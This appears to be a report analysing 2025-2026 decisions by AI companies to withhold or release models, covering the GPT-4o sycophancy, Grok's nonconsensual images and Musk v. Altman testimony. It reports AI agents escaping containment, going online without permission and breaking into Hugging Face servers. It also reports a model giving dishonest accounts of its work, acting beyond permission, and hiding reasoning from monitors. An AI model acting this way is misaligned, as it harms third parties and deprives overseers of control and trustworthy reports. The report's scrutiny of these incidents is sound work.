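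OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September, when demand for its GPT-6 Astra model exceeded its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Companies usually ration scarce capacity this way. Limited computing power may still have played a part in Anthropic's decision to hold its model back in April. If Anthropic couldn't have served the public anyway, it gave up less by holding the model back than it appears.

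Critics of OpenAI explained its handling of GPT-2 as a bid for publicity, and that explanation fits parts of this case too. Anthropic announced that its model had found thousands of unknown flaws, and published a very long document about a product most readers couldn't buy. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* noted that the June release came as the company prepared for a possible stock market listing. But a short refusal would have been enough for publicity, and Anthropic has kept the unfiltered models restricted for months, through several versions, giving up sales to security companies that would have paid. The leak also made it hard for Anthropic to say nothing.

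The launch partners look like valuable business contacts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google have invested in the company. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, which they could improve with a tool that smaller rivals lacked. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the partners.

But a company that cared only about the public would have chosen many of the same partners. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects hospitals that have never dealt with Anthropic. If Anthropic had wanted to reward its biggest customers, it would probably have let them use its best programming model for all their programming. It also gave access to Google, one of its main competitors. The partners surely gained an advantage, but I would expect a scheme designed to give them one to have looser terms.

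Anthropic may also have been protecting itself, since a wave of break-ins carried out with Claude would have made its share sale much harder. Either motive could explain the April decision, so the decision isn't evidence of which mattered more.

### Who went without

Every named launch partner was American. Hospital technicians, town water companies, small software firms and independent security researchers had no access in April unless they belonged to one of the 40 or so other organisations with access. Many would have benefited indirectly as the partners fixed common software. But nobody was using the model to search for flaws in programs a hospital had written for itself, and attackers can study a published fix to learn what flaw remains in systems that haven't installed it.

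Access had widened to about 200 organisations by early June, according to Anthropic, though TechCentral.ie put the number at several hundred. Ordinary customers, who wanted the model for programming or research rather than hacking, waited nine weeks for Fable 5, which was a real but fairly short loss.

Few people spoke for those left out. The Linux Foundation was the launch partner closest to small developers, and the $4 million in donations went to groups that protect software anyone can use. No launch partner represented patients, small businesses or people who merely depend on a computer system. The most prominent argument for wider access came from OpenAI, a competitor with similar tools to offer. Its April 2026 policy paper called for trusted defenders across society to get these tools, and predicted that advanced hacking abilities would soon spread beyond a few American companies. If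 that prediction is right, a long delay mainly deprives defenders of the tools.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, the month it first released a model it rated High for hacking. Customers prove who they are, and OpenAI relaxes the safeguards for those it trusts. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to customers in the highest tiers, Parameter reported. It is a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests for defensive work.

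In May, OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. ice-ice-bear (2026), a technology blog, describes three levels of access:

- Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, so that they can analyse malicious software or check that a repair works.
- Approved specialists get GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, for authorised attacks on systems they are testing.

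Outsiders lose less under this approach than when a developer withholds a whole model, because most people can use most of the model's abilities immediately. The approach also depends much more on the safeguards, because anyone who defeats them can use the dangerous abilities of a model that is already on sale. Anthropic adopted a similar design in June, when it split its model into Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

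Identity checks favour organisations that can easily document what they do, such as established security companies. A volunteer who maintains important free software may struggle to do the same. The government became another gatekeeper for the next model, GPT-5.6, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit it at first to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

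### The pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI's decisions in August and September affected training as well as release.

| Step in 2026 | What triggered it | What it cost | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in | Delays to research; more computing power for monitoring | OpenAI names nobody |
| Slower development and release of Astra, from 7 August | Tests that could not rule out the Critical level for hacking | Some internal work stopped; a later launch | OpenAI names nobody |
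| Release of Astra, 3 September | OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient | Some residual risk; interruptions to legitimate work | Leadership, under the framework |
| Pause in training the most capable models, from 20 September | A model's escape from its isolated environment | Eleven days of lost training | OpenAI names nobody |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 28 September | Dishonest reports and unauthorised actions in tests | A launch planned for October | OpenAI names nobody; its head of safety systems gave the reasons |

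OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the company's conclusion about Astra to the evening of 6 August. OpenAI told the public the next day and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. The quick disclosure exposed the company to awkward questions about a product it hoped to sell within weeks.

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer than the two-week pause in August. It estimated that monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The pause also put OpenAI at risk of falling behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just insisted it did not need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares.

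These costs make it hard to dismiss the pause as being just for show. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its models had just broken into another company, and customers and regulators would have blamed it severely if it had carried on and caused a second break-in. The pause therefore fails one of the tests suggested earlier, which is whether a company was careful when nobody would have blamed it for going ahead.

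Astra reached the public 27 days after the August warning. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying customers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Because the gap was so short and the next step was already promised, this looks more like a scheduled rollout than a staged release. OpenAI was more cautious about advanced hacking work, which it limited as described earlier. It also announced $1 billion in subsidised access to security tools for organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, as worries around AI capabilities grow*. That is ten times the credits Anthropic had promised, and it gives some help to defenders who can't pay.

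OpenAI released Astra even though one of its safeguards, monitoring the model's written reasoning, had become weaker. OpenAI found that Astra could control that reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra triggered roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model that hides more will also tend to trigger fewer warnings, but OpenAI had other evidence of good behaviour, including tests of Astra's actions, so the improvement in behaviour may well be real.

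Outsiders had little influence on the decision. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had completed its "standard testing process" with the government but declined to explain the process. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to reconsider the release. Nearly four weeks after the launch, he was still waiting for answers to key questions, according to his post reproduced in lamplighter's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026).

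### GPT-6.1 Astra

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links the second pause to the 20 September escape described earlier. During the pause, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI's new model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. But Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

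This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI will give up a product for safety. The 2025 framework sets no separate threshold for either fault, although its rules on hacking would require a model this good at hacking to behave reliably. Researchers inside the company raised the concerns, and management acted on them before anyone outside had used the model.

The timing also suited OpenAI. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. But OpenAI's annual developer conference was on the same day as that meeting and would have been an ideal place to show off a better model. Dishonesty about completed work also tends to drive customers away, so the company's interest and its users' interest largely coincided here.

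Several scientists welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held GPT-6.1 to a stricter standard than Astra or whether GPT-6.1 was much worse.

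OpenAI doesn't really dispute the general complaint. Three weeks earlier, its head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks, and called for mandatory national requirements.

### Model 2

Anthropic told Axios that its unreleased Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-written summary, instead says Anthropic kept the model from the public because of concerns about misalignment and hacking.

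Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and a company may not want to prepare a separate product for every modest gain. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic weighs harm to others.

Staff nevertheless used Model 2 heavily for programming, longer autonomous tasks, and generating data. Keeping it inside the company protected the public from misuse by customers, but not from the model's own mistakes or from faults its data might pass on to later models. While Anthropic gained a better tool for building its next products, users and third parties got no direct benefit.

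### Refusals that nobody announces

These cases became public in different ways. A leak revealed Mythos Preview before Anthropic was ready to announce it. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a Risk Report that its own policy requires it to publish. OpenAI chose to explain its decision on GPT-6.1 to a newspaper, but the two delays its safety committee had formally requested became public only because Zico Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit.

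Companies may have held back many more models than they have announced. A company might drop a model because it is dangerous and say nothing, to avoid alarming investors or helping competitors. Counting only the announced cases would then make the company look less careful than it is. But a company can also announce the refusals to release that make it look good and keep quiet about the times it overruled its safety staff.

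Even a complete list of refusals would be hard to interpret without knowing how many models each company had considered. If two companies each withheld one model, but one had three dangerous models and the other had 30, their records would be very different, though the public would see one refusal from each. When a model comes out on schedule, outsiders usually can't tell whether everyone inside the company agreed it was ready or someone asked for more time and was overruled.

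## Models that went ahead and harmed users or outsiders

OpenAI has said that staff had doubts about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, but that it released the update anyway. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. It also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

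### The GPT-4o update

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI did test for deception, but mainly to track progress.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't specifically warn of sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over their impression. It later described this as "the wrong call", without naming who made it.

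The numbers measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User approval therefore probably helped cause the fault and then helped the faulty model pass its test. It also leaves out everyone except the user. If a chatbot encourages a man's anger at his wife, he may rate the conversation highly even if it harms her.

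OpenAI also had a commercial interest in releasing the update, since people keep using a chatbot they enjoy. That doesn't show that anyone approved the update for the money. Staff could sincerely have thought that positive user feedback was their best evidence that the model was helping people.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could reach a great many people within days. OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update harmed or what the reversal cost the company.

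OpenAI did promise to treat faults of this kind as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was an impression. It seems to have kept that promise at least once, in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was not always honest about its work.

### The lawsuits and the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew the April update but kept offering GPT-4o, which it had launched in May 2024. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the groups allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". This allegation concerns the release of the model itself, so the suits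 don't measure the harm done in those few days in April.

Florida has since sued as well, alleging that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. By mid-November 2026, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. They allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to kill themselves or to hurt or kill others. If it did coach people to hurt or kill others, some of the victims were third parties. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

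None of this has been proven. The plaintiffs will have to show that the model contributed to a death, even though many people who use a chatbot in a crisis would have been in danger anyway. The alleged warnings matter more than the outcomes for judging how OpenAI makes decisions, because a careful decision can still end badly. A document dated before the launch in which staff described the danger would be strong evidence that the company knew the risk.

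OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently in February 2026, when it said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which is several hundred thousand people on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

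Some users relied on GPT-4o for company or advice, and may have been drawn to it by the same agreeableness that plaintiffs complain about in the lawsuits. Keeping the model could have deepened their dependence, but retiring it took away something they valued. They couldn't run it themselves because OpenAI had never published its weights. OpenAI's control over the model let it end the service, and had also let it undo the April update in a few days.

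When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, they were still future users, whose losses are easy to leave out of a release decision.

### Grok's images of real people

Unlike ChatGPT's users, many of the people in Grok's sexualised images had not chosen to use the chatbot. Grok, xAI's chatbot, works inside the social network X, which xAI also owns. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photographs that other people had posted. Users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

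xAI had reason to expect this. In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video tool produced topless footage of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. xAI's own usage policy banned pornographic images of real people, but that only told users what not to ask for. The company could have made the tool refuse. Its public statements in January 2026 did not identify who had approved the editing feature or whether anyone had objected.

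Two organisations estimated the number of images:

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times |
|---|---:|---:|
| Period | 11 days | 9 days |
| All images Grok posted on X | About 4.6 million | About 4.4 million |
| Sexualised images | About 3 million, of men, women and children | At least 1.8 million, of women |
| Images that appeared to sexualise children | About 23,000 | – |

The Center, a campaign group, worked from a random sample of 20,000 images. Its broad definition included people in underwear or swimwear. It didn't examine what users had asked for, so its total may include invented people, adults who had agreed, and photographs that were already revealing. The figure for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance could have moved it by about a fifth in either direction.

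Both estimates count images rather than victims, and one woman could appear in dozens of images. But even if only a tenth of the images in the newspaper's lower estimate showed real people who hadn't consented, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers, although people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned making unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the site from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that it still often produced sexualised images, even when they told it the person had not consented.

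By then governments had stepped in. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, under a law that allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on 16 January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. Some of xAI's customers wanted the images, and the women in them had no subscription to cancel, so the women depended on publicity and regulators to put pressure on the company.

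### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Critics say the release exposed the public to a risk that OpenAI's own rules required it to reduce, though nobody has identified a victim.

It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, so it applied its safeguards against malicious users.

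The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained about a different set of safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for any model rated High for hacking, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place at launch. California's law obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group believed OpenAI had broken the law too.

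OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. OpenAI's tests suggested that the model lacked this autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

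The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the framework wasn't ambiguous at all. Calvin is also one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, so the two critics of OpenAI are not entirely independent of each other.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its interpretation where critics could find it. But it wrote the rule, found it ambiguous and settled the ambiguity in its own favour in a document released with the model. It was also inconsistent about uncertainty. When it couldn't tell whether the model had reached the High level for hacking, it assumed that it had. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy either, but in that case it relied on indirect tests and concluded that the safeguards weren't needed.

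OpenAI stood by the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and in September Not For Private Gain still said only that "some have claimed" a breach. If there was a breach, the public may have been exposed to extra risk for months without anything going wrong. That exposure is a harm, even though it leaves no injured person who could sue over it.

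### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models other than GPT-5.3-Codex did roughly what the disputed safeguards were supposed to prevent. This makes the danger harder to dismiss as theoretical, though it doesn't prove that the watchdog was right about the GPT-5.3-Codex release.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on difficult hacking problems. It had left off some of the safeguards from its public products, as it normally does when measuring what a model can do, which made isolation and monitoring much more important. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running during these tests.

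Staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. About a month before the alert of 27 June, an internal team noticed agents, which are models working on tasks by themselves, communicating through an improvised message board. The team also saw agents going on the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI let the tests continue after the June alert, and again after the server crash described earlier. This spared OpenAI some delay but put companies at risk that didn't know the test existed.

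The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. The research groups METR and Redwood Research analysed the incident at OpenAI's request and found that about 700 agents had taken part. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal's technology chief told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left an opening that anyone on the internet could use, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

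OpenAI didn't find out for a week that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) gives the sequence in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. An internal tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, days after the attack had ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

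The investigation took 3 million hours of computing time on specialised chips. Three experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), though OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget. OpenAI also paused some training. Forlini thought the bigger financial risk was to OpenAI's share price when the company goes public.

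None of these figures measures what the intrusion cost Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, didn't sue. TechSpot reported that he asked OpenAI for full records of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, so that developers and researchers could build better defences. The $100 million is roughly 7 to 25 times the estimated cost of the investigation, but he didn't request it as compensation for damage.

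The states have been less forgiving. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and 15 states jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That announcement describes the experimental model as "released", but OpenAI was only testing it internally.

California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming, but it is hard to interpret without a description of each incident, since some may have been trivial.

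California argues in its complaint that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments, an argument close to the economists' idea of an external cost. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state objects to. The defendants include the company and the OpenAI Foundation.

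OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Anthropic and Meta have reported intrusions by their own models, which makes OpenAI less unusual but does little to help the companies whose systems the models entered.

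### How quickly the companies changed course

| Case | Early warning | What the company did | Publicity and legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts before launch | First fix three days after the rollout began | Complaints from users; lawsuits over the model came later |
| Grok's images | Press report on its video tool in August 2025 | Limited the feature to subscribers on 9 January, then announced a wider block on 14 January | Worldwide publicity, two national bans and several investigations |
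| GPT-5.3-Codex | Uncertainty about the model's autonomy | Defended the release | Some publicity; no announced penalty |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents' behaviour in May and June | Admitted responsibility on 21 July, then paused some training | Worldwide publicity, state investigations and a lawsuit |

OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update was the fastest reversal, though that case had the least immediate legal pressure. The company had the previous version ready, and the fault was annoying its own customers, so undoing the update was easy and good for business. xAI faced far more publicity but took longer, and its first step kept the feature for paying users. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, internal warnings didn't stop the tests, and the company changed course only after another company had disclosed the attack.

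Companies seem to respond faster to harm that their customers feel than to harm to outsiders, though four very different cases can't establish that. A more innocent explanation is that users tell a company straight away when its product irritates them, while outsiders may not know whose product has hurt them. That fits the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. It doesn't fit Grok well, because the images were public and people complained about them from the start.

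### Learning from wide use

Companies argue that some faults appear only when many people use a model. OpenAI made this argument after the GPT-4o update. It has extensive tests for the severe dangers it already knows about, but it said real use helps it find subtler problems, such as a change in tone, and learn what matters to people. For example, it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

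If a serious fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a company that tests 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If 500 million people then each have one conversation with the model, about 5,000 of them will run into the fault, and the company will probably hear about it. A trial with one million people would produce about ten cases, which may be enough to find the problem while harming far fewer people.

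So this is a good argument for releasing a model in stages, but a weaker one for giving it to everybody at once. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch. But more users don't help if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI had already run a small trial of the GPT-4o update, and missed the sycophancy because it was looking at what people liked. It didn't take 500 million users to notice something wrong, since some testers already had.

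The argument also assumes that the people harmed get something in return. ChatGPT users who put up with its faults get a better product, but the women in Grok's images got nothing. Hugging Face's case is more mixed, because other companies learned from the attack on it. The attack led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three intrusions by its models that it hadn't known about.

All four cases are here because something went wrong or somebody complained. Harmless releases don't lead to investigations, so nobody can use cases like these to estimate how often companies release models they should have held back. Some harmful releases are also missing, because the people they hurt never learned the cause.

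The same gap makes it hard to judge the decision to launch the April update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in a year, and it hasn't said how often testers thought an update felt slightly off. If they said so about every update and only the April one went badly, launching it was a reasonable decision that turned out wrong, but if they said so only about the April one, OpenAI ignored a very good warning.

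## What staff, directors and court testimony say about disputes

Objections to a release usually stay inside the company, but a lawsuit made some of OpenAI's public. In *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. Former directors and executives had to testify about how the company released ChatGPT and versions of GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023.

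The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI reviewed those models properly. Before the jury came in one day, the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI", Piedmont Exedra reported. Much of the testimony was about whether Altman and Musk could be trusted. Witnesses who didn't mention harm to the public may simply not have been asked about it.

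### ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a nonprofit board was supposed to oversee the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". Zilis is a weaker witness, because Musk's lawyers represented her and her answers in court often differed slightly from her earlier deposition, but she and Toner agree on the main point.

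The directors objected because they weren't told about ChatGPT's release beforehand, rather than because they expected it to harm people. OpenAI had launched it as a research preview, which a chief executive doesn't normally ask the board to approve. But directors can't weigh the harm a release might do to anyone if they only hear about it afterwards.

Musk's lawyers offered a commercial explanation for OpenAI's hurry. In a filing quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, they wrote that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to generate $100 million in revenue before it would invest another $10 billion. The two companies began negotiating in the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. The timing suggests a link, but this is one side's account and doesn't establish that the investment determined the launch date.

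Messages executives wrote at the time are better evidence, because they were written before anyone sued. In 2022 OpenAI's executives were worried about Stability AI, a competitor that published its models' weights. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, complained that OpenAI was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wanted to keep OpenAI's lead and get its technology to as many people as possible, but she wrote that rushing out a similar model "at any cost" because of a rival was "not in line at all with my motivations". Both considered the effect on a competitor, and Murati also considered what developers would gain. Neither mentions misuse in the messages Heath quotes, though they may well have discussed it elsewhere.

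### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint group, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Tasha McCauley, a former director, confirmed in a deposition that three incidents involving this group helped lead the directors to fire Altman in November 2023:

- Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
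- He had not told them that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the joint review.
- He had misrepresented the legal department as saying that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, didn't need a review.

McCauley mostly answered "yes" to a lawyer's descriptions, so the wording is the lawyer's. She also didn't explain, in the exchange Heath published, which enhancements lacked approval or how they might have affected users.

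Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". In effect, she was worried about the people whom a later, more dangerous model might harm if companies got used to skipping reviews.

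The GPT-4 Turbo dispute is better documented, but the accounts conflict. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go to the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said "No". Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. But according to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review.

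| Person | Account of GPT-4 Turbo | Source of knowledge | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Altman's claim was untrue, but the model was reviewed | Spoke to both Altman and Kwon | Runs a rival AI company |
| McCauley | Altman's claim was a reason to fire him | Saw screenshots | Voted to fire him |
| Sutskever | Didn't know whether the model was reviewed | Heard about the dispute from Murati | Voted to fire Altman, then supported his return |
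| Molo | Altman released the model without a review | A lawyer's argument, not testimony | Represented Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI |

Murati is the best source on whether the review happened, because she arranged it. Her account helps Altman on that point, although she was criticising him. She is a less certain source on whether he lied, because she relied on Kwon's version, and two people can leave the same conversation with different ideas of what a lawyer advised. In a memo to the directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of lying about this, but he later acknowledged under oath that he had never asked Kwon.

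If Murati's account is right, she won the dispute and the model got its review, but nobody has shown that the review changed the model or delayed its launch. She called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". She wanted him to stop undermining her ability to do her job, and that complaint did not address how the model might affect outsiders.

David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits hired by Musk's side, testified that a board shouldn't tolerate a chief executive who skips a review and misleads people about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. He had earned at least $300,000 from the case, and he gave his opinion on the assumption that Molo's version of the facts was correct.

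### Firing the chief executive

McCauley confirmed six reasons for firing Altman, four of which concerned a release or its review. The other two concerned the board itself. She agreed that Altman had stalled on adding an AI safety expert and had misrepresented her as wanting Toner to leave. Toner testified that the firing resulted from a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause, according to Fortune (2026).

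According to Toner, Altman helped deadlock the board over appointing a safety expert and generally proposed people with startup experience instead. The board had considered experts including Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Toner also thought that Altman and Greg Brockman had looked for an excuse to remove Adam D'Angelo because he was overseeing the company more actively. Altman had cited D'Angelo's conflict of interest as the head of Quora, whose chatbot product used models from OpenAI and its competitors. But Toner testified that the directors had agreed to rule out only people closely involved with companies training competing models.

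Altman returned within days, after staff had threatened to leave en masse (Fortune, 2024) and Microsoft had worked to restore him. The crisis coincided with a tender offer that would let employees sell shares. In a text message, an OpenAI executive estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's shares.

People had reasons besides money to want Altman back. Sutskever withdrew his support for the firing because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Murati thought the company was close to falling apart and that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process. But Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought Murati's documents mostly made her own story more confusing.

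Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives told the directors that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent. They disagreed about whose losses should count. The executives treated the company's survival as necessary for humanity to benefit, while Toner was prepared to judge the two separately.

The executives won, and three of the four directors who had approved the firing resigned, according to Courthouse News. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make the decision last. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they replaced the company's directors over a release that staff and investors wanted.

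When The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the directors. OpenAI argued in court that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to xAI, his own company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

OpenAI also had evidence of its safety work. Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Zico Kolter, besides describing the two formal delays, testified that about 200 people worked on safety there and that other teams had taken over some of the work of two disbanded safety teams. That is a lot of people, but the number doesn't show how often management listens to them.

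### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

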